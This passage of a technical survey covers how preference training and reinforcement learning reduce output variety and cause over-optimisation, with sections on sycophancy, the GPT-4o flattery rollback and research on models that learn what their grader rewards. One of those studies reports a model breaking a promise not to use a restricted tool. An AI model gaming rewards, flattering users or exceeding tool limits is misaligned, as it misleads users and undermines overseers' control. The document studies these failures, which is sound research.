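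If a change of prompt brings the other jokes back, preference training only made them unlikely answers to a request for one joke and did not erase them. The method's success does not show that raters' bias caused the problem, however, because Zhang and colleagues found that the prompt also increased variety in models that had been through SFT but not yet preference training.

### Training for variety

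Losses such as GEM and TOFU are designed to preserve variety during SFT. Several methods for preference training have the same aim but differ in what they change.

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), by Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), changes how developers pick pairs for DPO. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Developers ordinarily pair a high-scoring response, as chosen, with a low-scoring one, as rejected. DivPO pairs the most unusual of the high-scoring responses with the least unusual of the low-scoring ones. For the library-book prompt, it might pair a well-written swimming-pool opening, as chosen, with a clumsy version of the nervous handover, as rejected. Chung and colleagues (2025) instead give more weight to pairs whose chosen response is unlike the other responses to the same prompt. *Creative Preference Optimization*, by Ismayilzada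 and colleagues (2025), trains on preferences about several aspects of creativity.

Slocum and colleagues (2025) change the penalty. The KL divergence is the sum of two parts, one that rewards the model for spreading its probability (entropy) and one that penalises it for writing text that the reference model finds improbable (cross-entropy). The standard objective gives both the weight β. If entropy has its own weight, η, the same derivation as before leads to

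$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,\beta/\eta}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\eta}\right)$$

Setting η equal to β recovers the usual optimum. Setting it to 2β flattens the reference model's probabilities. If two openings are equally good but one was four times as common as the other, it becomes only twice as common. If raters have the bias described above, η = α + β would cancel it exactly. But a higher η also weakens the effect of the reward, and flattening the reference makes implausible text more likely. Xiao and colleagues ran into that problem when they trained a small model with a pure entropy bonus.

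Li and colleagues change the reward. Their method, DARLING (diversity-aware reinforcement learning), works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores their quality.
2. A classifier, trained on human judgements, groups responses that mean the same thing.
3. Each response gets a diversity score, which is the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning.
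4. DARLING multiplies quality by diversity and uses the result as the reward in GRPO.

Suppose six of eight openings describe the nervous handover, each with a quality of 0.9, and the other two are about the swimming pool and turning into a Tuesday. Each handover opening differs from two of the other seven, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/7, or 0.26. The other two openings each differ from all seven others, so their rewards equal their quality. If that is 0.7 for the swimming pool and 0.1 for the Tuesday, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Multiplying quality by difference therefore keeps training from favouring openings that are merely strange.

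Li and colleagues compared DARLING with three other methods, using each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chats. One of the three, GRPO-Unlikeliness, increases the reward for responses to which the model assigns a low probability.

| Training | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Creative-writing rating (Elo) | Different meanings | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
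| None | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 | 94.1% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6% | 724 | 3.53 | 93.2% |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 | 96.0% |

DivPO kept most of the model's variety but gained less in general quality than GRPO, and its creative-writing rating hardly changed. The comparison did not include ordinary DPO, so it is unclear whether DivPO's choice of pairs preserved the variety or whether ordinary DPO would also have reduced variety less than GRPO did.

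DARLING came first on every measure, including quality, even though its reward gives up some quality for variety. Li and colleagues think that rewarding variety makes the model explore more during training and so find better responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which judged the creative writing, favoured the DARLING model most for being interesting and original and for avoiding clichés. The 70-billion-parameter model also improved. Its creative-writing rating was 1,531 after DARLING and 1,261 after quality-only GRPO, and its responses had 4.26 different meanings compared with 2.31.

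The result for meanings deserves somewhat less weight because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human judgements as the one NoveltyBench uses to count meanings. The model was therefore trained for something very close to what the benchmark measures. The writing ratings do not have this problem, although they too come from a language model rather than from readers. Since the starting models had already been through preference training, the experiment shows that more of it need not reduce variety, but not how a model trained only on demonstrations would compare.

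### Essays written with a model's help

Sampling one model many times only approximates what happens when many people use it. Padmakumar and He (2023) studied this more directly by having people write essays alone, with GPT-3 or with InstructGPT. According to Shypula and colleagues' summary, essays written with InstructGPT, the RLHF-trained model, were less varied on embedding-based measures than those written with GPT-3, the base model.

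This loss of variety matters because an individual writer cannot see it. A suggestion that seems fresh to one writer may also be shown to a hundred others, so their essays can become more alike even if each one is good.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about training methods. InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 by both SFT on demonstrations and reward-model training, so either stage could be responsible. Writers also chose which suggestions to keep. If InstructGPT's suggestions were more useful, writers may have accepted more of them, which would have made their essays more alike even if the suggestions were as varied as GPT-3's. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to give writers the base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of one model and record how much of each version's text they keep.

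## Over-optimising a preference signal: experiments and a deployed case

Besides reducing variety, training hard against a preference signal can cause over-optimisation, in which the measured score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure declines. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it will overrate some outputs. Training then moves the language model towards those outputs because they score well.

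### A large reward model in place of people

Tracking the decline with human raters would be expensive, since they would have to judge outputs from many points in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead:

1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard.
2. In each of 100,000 pairs of outputs, they marked the one with the higher gold score as chosen.
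3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs.
4. They optimised a language model against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded both scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" gives an idea of what happens. Each row shows the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest among the samples:

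| Samples | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, which lets water into the road | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten samples, the proxy selected the right answer. A hundred samples included more wrong answers, and the proxy scored one of them far too high. Scores for a single riddle fluctuate, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

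The last row also shows a limit of the experiment. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, though few people would agree. "Gold" means only that this model supplied the labels. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation.

### Where the curve turns

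Gao and colleagues measured how far the model had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised model from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from the number of samples:

$$d^2 = \mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

They then fitted one curve to each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

$R$ is the average gold score, set to zero for the starting model. The constant $a$ describes the initial gain, and $b$ describes how strongly further optimisation works against it. Each method has its own values of both. (Gao and colleagues write α and β, but their β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.)

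The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues plot their fitted constants without listing them, so this example uses illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. The gold score then peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 samples. Choosing from 1,000 samples lowers the score only to 0.95, but choosing from 60,000 lowers it to 0.66, losing about a third of the gain.

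The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 4.06$, a KL divergence of about 16, where the gold score is again about 1. In this illustration, reinforcement learning needs four times the divergence for the same gain. In the real experiments, it also used far more, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimised.

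Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 samples, then found that it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small changes.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, while using four times as many did.

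Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain why the gold score falls. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An output that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, one point above average in true quality. The proxy overstates the improvement, but selecting more strongly for high proxy scores still improves true quality. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

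### Staying close, stopping early and collecting new labels

A larger β in the RLHF objective keeps the ideal model closer to the reference. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, though, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved, but at any given distance from the start, the gold score was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

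Both remedies require knowing roughly where the peak is. The proxy score can't show this because it rises both before and after the peak, so a developer needs separate judgements of samples from several points in training.

Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the model's current outputs and retrain the reward model. If a developer does this in $k$ rounds of equal length, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

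$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

With the constants used above and $d = 4.06$, two rounds raise the gold score from about 1.0 to 1.7, three to 2.1 and four to 2.4. Each additional round helps less, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining. The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it with real retraining. New comparisons also repeat whatever biases the judges have.

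How far a model can safely move depends on how many comparisons the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit by treating optimisation as choosing the best of many independent, normally distributed values. The gain over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many normal values grows very slowly with their number. Suppose $M$ is 300,000 and $p$ is 0.001. The limit stops rising at a KL divergence of about 6.4, and doubling the number of comparisons extends this only to 7.1.

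Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, and $\log M$ itself explained 99.0%. The data therefore barely distinguish these two forms, but they rule out growth in proportion to $M$ (57.1%) or its square root (80.3%). The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training it, so the exact limit may not apply to PPO or DPO.

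### The same rise and fall in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each. SLiC is a relative of DPO whose loss reaches zero once the margin is large enough. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

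Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference. With a small β, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, and at 6.9 billion parameters its win rate fell little or not at all. This fits the argument that a finite target for each pair keeps the model nearer the reference.

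Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$. The results are good evidence of a peak, but since both curves fit, they are only weak evidence about its exact shape.

The cause must differ from that in RLHF, since DPO does not ask a reward model to score unfamiliar text. Rafailov and colleagues point to outputs missing from the data. Suppose the library-book prompt has three possible openings, A, B and C. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen C. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, any distribution that keeps them equal minimises the DPO loss:

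| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minimum | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| Another minimum | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |

The loss depends only on the ratio between the outputs in each pair, so it doesn't limit how likely C can become. A real dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible outputs, so most are unconstrained in the same way. In RLHF, a model that starts to write C gets a score for it. The score may be wrong, but training may still make C less likely again.

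Rafailov and colleagues also used a single preference pair to train a small network on sequences of made-up actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data. Likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of the chosen output, can therefore shift probability to outputs nobody has judged.

Raising β does not remove the bad minimum in the example, because both distributions have the same ratio of A to B. It does give the model less opportunity to drift, because the model stops changing sooner. The weight on a pair drops below 0.05 once the gap between its two log-probabilities has grown by $3/\beta$, which is 30 at β = 0.1 and 6 at β = 0.5.

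It is hard to tell from training metrics when to stop training early. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between win rate and either training loss or the model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs. A person or another model therefore has to judge the model's outputs during training.

### Measurements on newer models

In online DPO, the model writes new pairs throughout training and a judge labels them, so training can respond to outputs that a fixed dataset would lack. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used this method in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* to train Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters to write stories. The judges were Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Some wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, and others answered directly. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit users' votes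 for human-written stories, supplied the judges' training labels and rated the results.

Over-optimisation still occurred. A story-writing model of 4 billion parameters, trained with a reasoning judge of the same size, reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would beat the final one about 85% of the time. A model trained with the original, untuned version of that judge finished slightly higher, at 542.

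Training against a more accurate judge did not reliably give better results. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but the direct judges led to a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. For one judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced better results than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy on what the model starts to write during training. The comparison between reasoning and direct judges does not show that reasoning itself causes the problem, because Raychev and colleagues trained the direct judges with SFT and the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning.

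Their results also complicate the advice to raise β. In a separate set of runs, the peak gold rating was 357 at β = 0.1 and 1,122 at β = 0.002, the smallest value they tried. These runs lasted only about 260 steps, so models held close to the reference may have learned too little. A larger β helps if training would otherwise continue past the peak, but it also slows learning before then.

The evidence on model size is also mixed. Gao and colleagues found that models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. In the DPO experiments, larger models were more resistant to over-optimisation. With Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest story-writing model peaked at about step 130, while the two smallest peaked near the end of roughly 460 steps. One possible reason is that larger models make better use of a fixed set of preference pairs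 but also exploit a live judge's weaknesses sooner.

A model could get high gold ratings despite an obvious fault. In one case, 94% of the stories from the best version of a model began with the same line. The gold model compared individual stories, so this repetition across prompts had little effect on the rating. The advantage of direct judges may depend on the rater. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the model trained with direct judges in 42, about half.

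### Length

A small preference in the data can grow during training, and answer length is one example. In many preference datasets the chosen outputs tend to be longer, partly because longer answers often contain more useful information. A model can learn this pattern without the reason for it, and then write longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised models give very long answers where short ones would have been better.

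Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the change in an output's log-probability during training could be predicted from its length alone. Length predicted more of the change in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more when the model stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to change, relies more on simple features.

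This is a problem for the KL penalty as a remedy, because the penalty limits how far a model moves from its reference, but much of the remaining change may be in length. Penalising length directly did not solve the problem either, so training evidently exploited other features as well. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse.

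A more general defence is to average the scores of several reward models or use the lowest. Suppose three reward models score the tornado answer 0.9, −0.2 and 0.1. Using the lowest score, −0.2, would stop training from favouring that answer. But if all three models learned from comparisons in which longer answers usually won, they will all overrate length, and combining them will not help. Similarly, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that combining reward models reduces but does not eliminate reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend.

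### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) traced it to preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found that a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's stated views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

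The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how far this can go. Suppose that 3% of the reference model's answers flatter the user, and that raters prefer the flattering version of an answer 55% of the time. If nothing else distinguishes the two versions, ideal training gives:

| Training | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers of which 3% flatter | 3% |
| Preference optimisation, β = 0.1 | 19% |
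| Preference optimisation, β = 0.05 | 63% |
| Preference optimisation, β = 0.02 | 99.9% |

The reward model in this example predicts the raters' choices perfectly. More comparisons from the same raters would only add evidence that they like flattery. A larger β would help, but it would equally weaken the effect of every preference the developer wants the model to learn. It would be better to change the judgements, for example by asking raters to check the facts before they choose.

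### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, describes the training and testing.

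OpenAI trains these models with SFT on ideal responses, then with reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, an answer that endorses a user's bad plan scores −1 on the main signal and +2 on user feedback, while a frank answer scores 0 on both. If the main signal has a weight of 80%, the flattering answer's total is −0.4, so training favours the frank answer. At 60% the total is +0.2, and training starts to favour flattery although neither signal has changed. Whether using several reward signals prevents this depends on which errors each one makes and how much weight it has.

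OpenAI ran several checks before releasing the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their comments were mostly about tone, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive response from users.

That trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people tend to reward agreement in the moment, they will do so in both the trial and the training data. The expert testers provided a more independent check than the trial.

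By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation) late that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy before releases and would block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

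The case shows that over-optimisation can reach very many people, but it is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish results for the same update without the feedback signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change that signal caused.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

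Length and flattery are habits that happen to score well. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Recent research on this possibility covers reinforcement learning as a whole, including training with verifiable rewards, not just preference optimisation.

Such a model is hard to recognise, because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate the two by changing what the model believes:

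1. They write synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, in which graders reward one coding style and another party, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They fine-tune another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They count how often each copy uses the first style.

If the first copy uses the coding style in 70% of programs and the second in 30%, the 40-point difference measures how strongly the model favours the grader's preference over the developer's. A model that followed the developer would have a negative score. Swapping the preferences matters because documents about a coding style could make the model use it more often, regardless of who they say likes it.

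Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, but no similar trend appeared when the documents set two other parties against each other. The result also extended beyond coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. What the model thought the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one.

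The evidence so far comes from few training runs. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, so this does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not have this effect.

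The variety of training tasks may affect what a model learns. If a model trains on one kind of programming task, a narrow trick such as skipping difficult tests can earn a high reward. If it trains on a thousand kinds, each trick helps on only a few of them, while working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches this hypothesis through a simple mathematical model. More broadly, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) offers a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during training.

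### Errors that SFT copies

Plain SFT does not reward the model for writing something the demonstrators would not have written. It typically fails by copying their mistakes, such as the quoted order numbers in the ticket example. More training brings the model's error rate closer to the demonstrators' but does not reward the model for exceeding it.

SFT can also train a model to sound confident about facts it hasn't learned. Suppose a demonstrator knows when a bridge opened and writes the date without hedging. If the model didn't learn that date in pretraining, the example still raises the probability of a plain, confident answer, so the model may invent a date when asked about another unfamiliar bridge. Developers can include demonstrations that express uncertainty, but where to express it depends on what the model learned in pretraining, which the demonstrator usually can't see.

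SFT and DPO also seem to tolerate different amounts of training. Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT for 16 passes through their demonstrations because human ratings kept improving, whereas some of the DPO models got worse after a quarter of one pass. The models, tasks and judges differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is consistent, though, with the fact that the DPO loss can keep falling as probability moves to text that nobody has judged.

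Demonstrations can also teach a model to please a particular judge. To check their test of whom a model has learned to please, Højmark and colleagues used SFT to make three sycophantic versions of an open model, one towards the user, one towards the grader and one towards OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the correct target for each version on short programming tasks.

The protection disappears if a reward model selects the demonstrations. Suppose a developer samples 147 outputs per prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and runs SFT on the results. The ideal SFT model has the same distribution as best-of-147, which is exactly at the peak in the earlier illustration. A second round with the same reward model will go past the peak.

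## Variety in released models, by training stage and across makers

Some developers publish the model from every training stage, so outsiders can see where variety disappears in a full-scale pipeline. Olmo 3 is especially informative because several lines of training branch off from one base model. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of its 7-billion-parameter models:

- the base model
- the Think model after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning
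- the Instruct model, which answers without writing out its reasoning, after the same three stages
- six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning

Every model wrote 16 outputs to each prompt in 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and code to stories and contested questions about values. For the Think models, the researchers deleted the written-out reasoning and scored only the final answer. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance:

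| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both ended with about a third of the base model's variety, but they lost it at different stages.

Variety of meaning fell. On story prompts, Think's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to 2.6, which means that 16 stories went from being about as varied as seven completely different ones to fewer than three. Over the same training, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Quality also rose sharply, with a judge model preferring the final Think model's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

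The loss was greater on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, where both lines kept only 22% of the base model's variety. Embedding distance cannot show which opinions disappeared, or whether any did. A classifier that checks whether two answers contradict each other found slightly more contradiction than agreement among Think's answers, and the reverse among Instruct's. Think may therefore have kept a wider range of views than its embedding score suggests, or it may have been inconsistent.

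The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety, but on many tasks they had hardly changed. They solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. The RL-Zero model trained on following instructions is a better test because it clearly improved. Its score on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, rose from 44.7% to 59.7%, and its outputs on that benchmark became more varied (0.397, compared with 0.349 for the base model). Reinforcement learning against a checker can therefore improve a model without making its outputs less varied, at least for a gain of that size.

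### Two teachers or many sources

After SFT, Think's output was 62% less varied than the base model's, and Instruct's was 38% less varied. Both models went through SFT, so the method alone cannot explain the difference. Karouzos and colleagues point to the demonstrations. Think's came mostly from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. SFT trains a model to copy its demonstrators' habits, such as the stock opening in the same group's domain-shift study, so a model trained mostly on two similar teacher models should produce less varied output.

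The comparison is seriously confounded because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Training on the broader demonstrations raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. In one way this strengthens the case that the data matters, because the same loss function reduced variety on one dataset and increased it on another. Correct answers also became more varied. On MATH-Algebra, a set of algebra problems, the embedding distance among them was 0.051 after Think's SFT and 0.110 after Instruct's.

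But the confound makes it impossible to say how much variety the base model would have lost if trained directly on Instruct's demonstrations. Apart from their number of sources, the two datasets also differed in that Instruct's left out the written reasoning and added examples of calling tools.

The DPO figures need similar care, because a stage can only remove what earlier stages have left. DPO removed 4 of the 38 points left in Think (about 11%) and 23 of the 62 left in Instruct (about 37%), so the difference between the models is smaller in relative terms but still large. The preference data may explain part of it, since Instruct's data, unlike Think's, included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

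The averages also hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | −9 | −63 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | −39 | +21 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Real users' requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |

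For stories and users' requests, variety was already low after SFT in both the Think and Instruct lines, and DPO reduced it little further. Karouzos and colleagues write that Think lost more variety than Instruct at SFT on all 15 tasks, but in their results Instruct lost more on IFEval and WildBench.

DPO removed most of the variety in Instruct's news summaries, but the summaries before DPO were poor. Instruct's summaries beat the reference summary in 20% of comparisons after SFT and in 95% after DPO. Some of the variety that DPO removed was probably among bad summaries.

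A direct test of the data explanation would start from one base model and run SFT on equal numbers of demonstrations from one, two and ten teachers. Karouzos and colleagues reasonably advise developers to use more teachers when variety matters, but they did not test this advice.

They tested whether writing out reasoning makes the final answers more alike by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section, which forced them to answer immediately. Variety barely changed on most tasks, while accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on geometry problems. They conclude that the loss of variety comes from the model's parameters, not from writing out reasoning first.

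Summaries are an exception that the paper's conclusion does not mention. When Think wrote without reasoning, the embedding distance between its summaries of the same Reddit post doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, winning 13% of comparisons with the reference, down from 38%.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, because wrong answers differ from right ones and often from each other. For this reason, Shypula and colleagues counted only outputs good enough to use. On six benchmarks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all 16 outputs for a prompt and among only the correct ones. If both distances fall by the same amount, the model's right answers have become more alike, but if only the overall distance falls, training has mainly removed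 errors.

The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on four of the benchmarks. The last column divides the fall among correct outputs by the fall among all outputs:

| Benchmark | All outputs | Correct outputs | Share of the loss found among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
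| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming problems) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

An IFEval prompt might limit length but leave the content open, so a model could meet the constraint in 16 quite different ways. After post-training, the model met such constraints more often, but its responses were more similar in content. On HumanEval, by contrast, most of the lost variety had come from programs that did not work.

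The shares that Karouzos and colleagues report for IFEval (83%) and HumanEval (less than 10%) fit this pattern. They also report 38% for MBPP, but their published averages imply about 62%, so the 38% may be the share due to removed errors. If so, MBPP resembles the mathematics benchmarks more than it resembles HumanEval, and it would be wrong to conclude that narrowing in code is generally just the removal of bugs.

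The HumanEval result also rests on few problems. A problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice. In 16 attempts, the base model solved only 23 of the 164 problems (14%) at least once, presumably among the easiest, while Instruct solved 98%. The figures therefore compare correct answers to different sets of problems.

Narrowing matters for majority voting, in which a program samples several answers and keeps the most frequent one. Voting works when the wrong answers vary. If a model answers correctly in 7 of 16 samples, the right answer wins when the nine wrong answers are all different but loses when they are all the same.

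On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's score from 56.0% to 80.4%. It raised the Think model's score by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%, but that model had little room to improve. MATH-Algebra allows a fairer comparison, because the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed both solved about 49% of problems at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied as the Think model's, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

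Voting can also lower a model's score. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Think fell from 8.6% to 6.9% because the most frequent answer was often a misconception. The base model also fell, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so post-training did not create this problem.

### The previous generation of the same model

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) studied the stages of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, in *I've Seen How This Goes*. They used a measure of variety that needs no embeddings. It relies on a language model's ability to pick up patterns from the text it has just read:

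1. A base model, here Qwen2.5-3B, reads nine responses to a prompt and then the tenth. The measure records how surprising the tenth is, in bits per byte of text, averaged over different orderings. Call this $a$.
2. The same model reads each response without the others. Call the average surprise $h$.
3. The score is $2^{-h} \times a$. The first factor keeps gibberish, which is always surprising, from counting as variety.

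If ten responses average 1 bit per byte when read separately, and reading nine of them first lowers the surprise of the tenth to 0.8 bits per byte, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the responses are near-copies and the surprise drops to 0.1 bits per byte, the score is 0.05. Random characters that average 6 bits per byte, whether read separately or after the others, score 0.09.

Khoriaty and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from each stage of the 7-billion-parameter model:

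| Stage | Instructions (AlpacaEval) | Open-ended prompts (NoveltyBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Variety fell at every stage, mostly at SFT and hardly at all during reinforcement learning. This resembles the averages for Olmo 3's Instruct line, but in the Think line, reinforcement learning restored a little variety. The two studies used different measures, training data and sampling, each of which could contribute to the difference in results.

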